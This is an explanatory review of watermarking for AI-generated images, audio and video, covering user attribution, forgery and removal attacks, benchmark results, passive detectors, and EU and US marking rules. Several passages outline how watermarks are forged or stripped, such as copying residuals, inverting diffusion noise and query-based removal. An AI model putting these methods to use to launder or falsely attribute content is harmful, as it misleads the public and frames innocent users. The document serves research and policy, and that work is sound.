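If every image from a generator has the same watermark, the detector can't identify which user generated it. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, assign each user a different watermark. The detector decodes a string from the image and compares it with every user's watermark. If the best match reaches a threshold, the detector classifies the image as AI-generated and attributes it to that user.

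The obvious danger is that an unmarked photograph will match somebody's watermark by chance. If the chance is *q* for one watermark, then for *s* users with independently chosen watermarks it is

$$1-(1-q)^s$$

Jiang and colleagues use 64-bit watermarks and a threshold of 0.9, which requires 58 matching bits. They allow for a decoder biased towards 0 or 1, so each bit can match with a probability of up to 0.55. The chance of attributing a photograph to someone who had nothing to do with it is then at most about 6 in 10 billion with one user, 0.06% with a million users, 6% with 100 million and 46% with a billion.

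Most of this risk comes from the allowance for bias. If every bit were a fair coin toss, the figure for 100 million users would be about 0.05%. The bound is pessimistic because it is calculated as if every bit were biased by the full amount towards a match. Jiang and colleagues found a false match rate close to zero among 1,000 real photographs with 100,000 simulated users. But the bound for that many users is 0.006%, which is too low to check with 1,000 photographs.

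A provider with 100 million users could bring the bound below 1 in 10,000 by requiring 61 matching bits, but that would allow only three wrong bits, and edited images often have more. Edits are a problem even if only 58 bits must match. Jiang and colleagues calculate that, with 100 million users, the detector identifies the right user at least 99.99% of the time if 99% of bits survive. If only 90% survive, and bits fail independently as their analysis assumes, just 54% of images match their user's watermark in at least 58 bits.

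An AI-generated image could also match the wrong user, which is more likely if two users have similar watermarks. Jiang and colleagues therefore choose each new watermark to be as different as possible from the existing ones. Finding the best choice is computationally intractable in general, so they approximate it. The algorithm starts with a random string, finds the existing watermark closest to it, and flips bits where the two agree. It repeats this up to eight levels deep, and if it still can't find a string different enough, it relaxes the requirement by one bit and tries again.

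With 100,000 users, the watermark tested agreed with the most similar other watermark in 47 of 64 bits, compared with 56 when Jiang and colleagues chose watermarks at random. Suppose an image matches its true user's watermark in 58 bits and differs in six. If that watermark agrees with another user's in 47 bits, the image can match the other user's in at most 53, so the detector can't attribute the image to that user. If the two watermarks agree in 56 bits, the limit is 62, and the detector might. Choosing a watermark takes 24 milliseconds, which is fast enough to do when a user registers.

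In tests with 100,000 users and unedited images, the detector identified the right user more than 94% of the time, even for the user with the worst results. This accuracy depends on the watermark surviving. Accuracy stayed high after mild JPEG compression but fell sharply at quality settings below 40, and an attacker with the decoder could reduce it to zero without visibly damaging the image.

### Copying a watermark onto another image

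In a January 2026 revision of the attribution paper, Jiang and colleagues argued that framing another user remains difficult without access to the watermarking system, since the forger doesn't know the victim's watermark. They tested an attack that averages many watermarked images to isolate the pattern they share. It failed to forge a watermark on any of 1,000 photographs under Stable Signature or two newer methods, WAM and PRC.

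Later research suggests that view was too optimistic, because a forger can copy a watermark without knowing what it is. In *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimated what a victim's image had looked like before watermarking and subtracted the estimate from the watermarked image. This left a faint residual that contained much of the watermark, which they added to a different photograph. When they had several images from the same victim, they averaged the residuals to cancel out traces of the pictures.

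They also found that training a watermark to survive alterations can make it easier to copy. A decoder trained to find the message in a noisy image also gets better at finding it in a residual pasted onto another picture, and the training also makes the encoder embed a stronger signal. The table gives the share of a 100-bit watermark that the decoder recovered from images forged using 30 of the victim's images or only one. The noise training is the kind used for certified detectors, with σ = 0.1.

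| Watermark and test images | Victim's images used | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp, everyday scenes | 30 | 66.5% | 91.1% |
| StegaStamp, everyday scenes | 1 | 67.9% | 79.8% |
| HiDDeN, everyday scenes | 30 | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| HiDDeN, everyday scenes | 1 | 53.3% | 62.9% |
| HiDDeN, faces | 1 | 55.2% | 74.5% |

A 100-bit watermark needs 69 matching bits for a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Noise training therefore turned StegaStamp from a borderline case into one that a forger could copy reliably. HiDDeN, on which Gong's group built its certified detector, was much harder to copy. Its result for faces would still pass the 69-bit test on average, but not the 0.83 threshold that the group used for 30 bits.

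The certified detector's upper bound does not protect against a copied watermark, because the copy is about as large a perturbation as the original watermark. Its *R* is about 9, estimated from the image quality that Zhang and colleagues report for HiDDeN with noise training on everyday scenes.

The design of the watermark seems to matter more than its training. In *Residual Transferability in Neural Image Watermarking*, Dong, Li and Wang (2026) measured how well the exact residuals of five watermarks worked on unrelated images, from 0 (random guessing) to 1 (perfect copying). Three scored at least 0.98, while HiDDeN scored 0.28 and RivaGAN 0.08, although the training methods were similar. HiDDeN's encoder combines the message with local image details at every point, so its pattern works less well on another image. When Dong and colleagues removed this feature, HiDDeN became much easier to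 copy. The two studies are compatible because noise training can make a given design easier to copy, while the choice of design accounts for the larger differences.

For existing watermarks, Dong and colleagues propose scrambling the message with a code calculated from the image's content. If someone copies the watermark to another image, it unscrambles to the wrong message. This cut the average success rate of two copying attacks to below 0.25% on the three most vulnerable watermarks.

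A provider can't always solve the problem by adjusting the threshold. Müller and colleagues studied four watermarks for generators that build an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. Three were fairly easy to remove but hard to forge without the provider's model. The fourth, BitMark, survived nearly every removal attack, but adding a simple repeating pattern to a photograph was enough to forge it. Some forged images scored higher on BitMark's detector than genuine watermarked images did after a removal attack, so no threshold could stop both forgery and removal.

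Watermarks hidden in a diffusion model's random starting noise have a different weakness, because anyone can run a public model backwards to estimate that noise from a watermarked image. A forger can then generate a new picture from the same noise, or adjust a real photograph until it appears to have come from that noise. In tests reported in *PP-Mark* (2026), forgeries made from a single watermarked image fooled the detector 92% to 97% of the time for Tree-Ring and every time for Gaussian Shading, which stores a string of bits in the starting noise. The forger in these tests had the same model as the provider, which makes the attack easier.

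PRC can also be forged, despite its perfect result against the averaging attack in Jiang and colleagues' test. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that PRC uses a fresh pattern for every image, so averaging many images reveals nothing, but a forger can still copy the starting noise of one image. The paper's remedy, Tripwire-WM, stores a summary of the picture's content in a part of the starting noise that PRC leaves unused. If the watermark is present but the summary doesn't match the picture, the detector reports a forgery, so the provider learns that someone is misusing its watermark.

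In tests on everyday scenes, Tripwire-WM accepted none of the forgeries made from real photographs and at most 1.8% of newly generated ones, while still accepting at least 99% of genuine images. An earlier defence had accepted up to 55% of the first kind of forgery and up to 46% of the second. But Wang and colleagues assume that forgers can't query the detector and don't have the network that summarises the picture, so the provider couldn't offer this detector to the public.

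## What the findings mean for rules on marking AI content

Gong co-authored one set of policy recommendations, *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop that Google, Stanford University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison organised in October 2023. His thirteen co-authors include Zhengyuan Jiang and researchers from Google and DARPA, the US military's research agency. The paper argues that legislation should reflect what watermarks can do in each medium, because methods for text, images, audio and video differ in how much they degrade the content and how easily an attacker can defeat them. It adds that existing rules mainly bind AI companies, and that lawmakers could extend them to users and attackers and consider "the legal implications" of trying to remove a watermark.

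The paper concludes that no existing watermark works in all circumstances against a powerful attacker, and it identifies uses where this weakness is acceptable. Watermarks suit low-stakes tasks, such as keeping AI output out of training data. They also suit settings where attackers have little access to the decoder, or where the edit that removes the watermark would spoil the content. For example, flipping an image might defeat a watermark, but flipping a document would make it useless. Finally, watermarks could help to verify a document or prove who owns it, because these uses only require the watermark to resist forgery, not removal.

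Proof of ownership is the weakest of these suggestions. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, point out that for most watermarks, anyone can take an existing image and construct a key that makes it appear to be theirs. With a bit-string watermark, someone could run a decoder on a stranger's photograph and claim the output as their own watermark. The false positive calculation doesn't protect against this, because it applies only if the owner chose the string before seeing the photograph. A convincing claim would need a watermark registered in advance and a method that resists copying.

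Gong's talks are narrower than the joint paper. His December 2024 slides list the EU AI Act and a US executive order as background but contain no advice for lawmakers. He advises developers not to publish the parameters of their watermarking models. He judges that learned watermarks withstand ordinary edits, as well as attackers who can make only a few queries or train only a few substitute models, but he calls them "broken" against attackers with more resources.

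### How watermarks perform in each medium

Christodorescu and colleagues noted that researchers had paid little attention to attacks on audio and video. Gong's group then built a benchmark for each. *AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested three audio watermarks against 15 kinds of alteration, using 20,000 five-second recordings of speech in 25 languages and 20,000 clips from English audiobooks. *VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested four video watermarks against 12 kinds of alteration, using 1,350 videos from three AI generators. For images, *AI-generated Image Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested four watermarks against 11 kinds of alteration.

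| Test | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | At least 99% correct | Error rates below 1% | Error rates near zero |
| Removal by ordinary edits | StegaStamp survives, but strong JPEG compression often defeats Stable Signature and Tree-Ring | Three compression formats remove watermarks while the sound stays good | Strong JPEG or MPEG-4 compression works, with visible damage |
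| Forgery by ordinary edits | Fails | Fails, except with very coarse rounding of the signal | Fails |
| Removal by queries | Works on some watermarks after many queries | Works after many queries, except on AudioSeal | Works, most easily on VideoSeal |
| Forgery by queries | Fails or ruins the image | Ruins the sound | Mostly fails |
| Removal or forgery with the decoder | Works on all three tested | Works on all three | Works on all three tested |

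Audio shows why one rule for all media would be hard to write. The three formats that removed the watermarks were Opus, which is common in internet calls, and two based on neural networks, EnCodec and SoundStream. Someone could therefore strip the watermark from a cloned voice just by playing the recording over an internet call. All three watermarks had undergone adversarial training only on other alterations. They were robust to filtering, echo and changes of speed.

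Part of this result no longer holds for newer methods. *StreamMark* (2026) presents an audio watermark whose decoder recovered more than 99.89% of the message after Opus compression. A 2024 rule that treated Opus as an unavoidable weakness of audio watermarks would have been out of date by 2026.

The audio tests also allowed more false alarms. Liu and colleagues used 16-bit watermarks and accepted false-alarm rates of up to 1%, whereas the image and video tests mostly aimed for 1 in 10,000. Timbre, one of the audio methods, required at least 13 of the 16 bits to match, which a random string achieves about once in 94 tries. A 16-bit watermark can reach 1 in 10,000 only if every bit has to match, and a detector that strict would miss many more altered clips than the benchmark reports.

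When Liu and colleagues added random noise, all three methods lost the watermark more often in women's voices than in men's. The gap was statistically significant for AudioSeal, the most robust of the three. The same noise would therefore make AI imitations of women harder to catch than imitations of men. Robustness also differed between languages, but it showed no consistent pattern by age.

A video detector must combine its readings from many frames, and Jiang and colleagues found that the method it uses affects how well it resists watermark removal and forgery. Flagging a video once a set number of frames carry the watermark is the hardest method to evade, because an attacker must remove the watermark from most of the video, but it is also the easiest to forge against, because altering a few frames is enough to get a genuine video flagged. A majority vote resists forgery better. VideoSeal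 averages the bitwise accuracy of all frames, so an attacker who heavily alters some of them can pull the average below the detection threshold. A regulator that requires only "robust" detection therefore leaves the provider to choose between missing deepfakes and flagging real videos as AI-generated.

### Watermarks or passive detectors

Guo and colleagues also compared watermarks with passive detectors. They assembled four datasets, each with 11,000 real and 11,000 AI-generated images. To stop the detectors from relying on subject matter, they generated the AI images from the captions of the real ones. They trained three academic passive detectors on each dataset and tested them on held-out images from the same source, which should have helped the detectors.

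The best passive detector, DE-FAKE, averaged 96.5% accuracy, compared with 99% to 100% for the watermarks. Its false positive rate was 5% or 6% on three of the four datasets, while Guo and colleagues set the watermark thresholds to keep that rate below 1 in 10,000.

Passive detectors did much worse on unfamiliar data. One called UnivCLIP scored 99% on the dataset it had trained on and 58% on another. Across all such pairings, average accuracy was 29% lower than on familiar data. Compression widened the gap between passive detectors and watermarks. At JPEG quality 40, DE-FAKE fell to 88% on one dataset, while smoothed StegaStamp, which uses the group's certified method, stayed at 100%. Smoothed StegaStamp was also about 48 times faster than DE-FAKE.

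Commercial detectors were less predictable. Hive classified all 200 test images correctly, possibly because its training data included similar ones, but missed 23% of the AI images once Guo and colleagues added noise. Illuminarty's accuracy fell from 80% to 57%, while both watermarks in this test stayed at 100%.

Guo and colleagues recommend watermarks over passive detectors wherever both can be used. That condition matters because every AI image in the watermark tests carried a watermark. If half the AI images on a platform came from generators that don't add one, even a perfect watermark detector would miss that half. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that passive detectors are still needed for images made before watermarking began, and for images from a public model that someone has altered so that it adds no watermark, as Gong's group did with Stable Signature. A platform therefore needs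 both, but it should treat a passive detector's result as much weaker evidence.

### What the rules require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Companies with systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the limitations of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Act leaves the technical detail to standards and codes of practice.

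This wording is close to the workshop paper's recommendation because it ties the duty to what each medium allows. It also makes research like the group's benchmarks relevant to compliance. For example, a provider whose audio watermark fails after Opus compression will find it harder to argue that the failure is unavoidable now that another method survives it.

Fábrega and colleagues see a problem with such wording because a standard of technical feasibility changes as the technology does, and "robust" has no single meaning. If one watermark survives cropping but not compression and another does the reverse, neither is simply more robust. Robustness also trades off against quality, since the most robust visible mark would cover the whole picture.

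The United States has no equivalent federal requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Department of Commerce to develop guidance on watermarking and content authentication, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order's main technical product was *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4), a 2024 report of non-binding guidance from the government's standards agency. According to Fábrega and colleagues, the report describes the weaknesses of watermarks in much more detail than the bills they studied. For instance, it warns that compression, cropping or scaling can remove some invisible watermarks, and that malicious users can easily strip the safeguards from freely available models.

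Fábrega and colleagues analysed 43 bills and laws from the US and EU, along with six other policy documents, published between January 2022 and January 2025. Only seven of the 43 had become law. They found several mismatches with the technology:

- Fourteen of the 43 require AI providers to mark their output, and all fourteen state the duty so broadly that, read literally, it can be impossible to meet. A chatbot asked for a single vowel has no room to hide a watermark in its answer.
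- Only two of the fourteen that call for an invisible mark mention how anyone would detect it.
- Ten mention robustness, but none mentions any other technical property, such as resistance to forgery or the rate of false alarms.
- Five use the word "watermark" without defining it.

Researchers, like lawmakers, use "watermark" to mean different things. Guo and colleagues list OpenAI among the companies that have deployed watermarks, but the page they cite describes metadata attached to DALL·E 3 images. Fábrega and colleagues count invisible signals in the content itself, but not metadata, and found that only Google, Meta and Amazon had deployed such watermarks as of September 2025. Google's SynthID covered text, images and audio. OpenAI had developed a watermark for text but chose not to use it, partly because it was easy to remove. In a survey, 30% of ChatGPT users said they would stop using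 the service if it watermarked its output. Fábrega and colleagues argue that companies have little commercial reason to mark their content, so wide adoption may depend on legal pressure.

Seven of the documents would also prohibit removing a mark, a kind of measure the workshop paper suggested lawmakers consider. Fábrega and colleagues warn that such bans could criminalize people who compress an image and deter research into watermarks' weaknesses. Read literally, a ban could cover the experiments of Gong's own group. Only one of the seven, an Ohio bill, was limited to people who intended to conceal that the content was AI-generated. A workable ban would need that limit and an explicit exemption for research, because the detector can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary edit.

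### The public-detector dilemma

A mark is of little use to the public if only the company can check it. Article 50 doesn't specify who must be able to detect the mark, but California's S 942, one of the seven enacted laws, requires providers to offer a public detection tool, both on a website and through an interface that other software can use. Such an interface would help a newsroom check thousands of pictures, but it would also let an attacker automate the queries that black-box removal needs.

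Limits on queries would have to be tight. When Jiang and colleagues attacked video watermarks, the perturbation shrank most within the first 100 queries. Hive's website, for example, allowed 100 a day, and an attacker with several accounts could make more. Detectors should also not return a score, because in some attacks the attacker uses it to judge whether each change has helped.

Better watermarks ease the dilemma. Guo and colleagues allowed one attack up to 10,000 queries per image, and it still rarely removed smoothed StegaStamp's watermark. Another attack always evaded detection but visibly damaged the image. A provider could open a detector for a watermark like this to the public with much less risk than one for a weaker watermark, although a stronger attack might change that.

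Keeping a detector secret also protects a watermark less than it seems to, because the transfer attack from Gong's group and MarkNull both remove watermarks without querying the detector. Closing the Gemini service that let the MarkNull team check for SynthID would have made their result harder to confirm, but it wouldn't have stopped the team from removing the watermark.

The benchmarks suggest a compromise of letting the public query the detector while keeping the decoder private. The main risk from query attacks is that they remove watermarks, since attempts to forge watermarks this way mostly failed in all three media. Attackers who had the decoder could do both, with changes too small to notice. In the image tests, altering pixel values by at most 1% of their range removed every watermark, and half that was enough to forge one. Keeping the decoder private blocks the most precise attacks,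 but it doesn't stop forgers from copying a watermark from one image to another.

Marking AI content can also be worthwhile even if a determined attacker can remove the mark, because many people who share such content don't try to hide its origin. The benchmarks support this argument for images and video, where the better watermarks survive ordinary compression and editing. Labels on that content would help platforms, and also developers who want to keep AI output out of their training data. The argument is much weaker for fraud and political disinformation, because the people behind them have a strong motive to remove the mark or use a generator that doesn't add one. Widespread labels could even help them if viewers come to assume that unlabelled content is real.

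### Adding signed metadata

Some of these weaknesses are reasons to add a second kind of mark, signed metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press, publishes a standard for it. The software or camera that creates a file attaches a record of its origin and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, but forging it requires the key, so public checking doesn't create the risk that it does for a watermark. However, the record is separate from the content, so a screenshot does not include it.

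Unlike metadata, a watermark can survive a screenshot, but attackers can forge it and it holds very little information. S 942 requires the hidden disclosure to include the date and time of creation, among other details. Recording the time to the nearest second over a span of 34 years takes 30 bits, all that HiDDeN held in the group's tests. That leaves no room for the provider's name or for correcting errors. If a provider uses both metadata and a watermark, the metadata can hold the full record while the watermark carries a short identifier that points to a stored copy.

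The combination also helps the victims of forgery. If someone adds a fake watermark to a news photograph to discredit it, the photographer can produce the original file with the camera's signature. But this works only for people who have signing equipment, and NIST warns that many authors would struggle to manage their own keys and certificates. Fábrega and colleagues add that records of who made something, when and where can expose people who need to publish anonymously.
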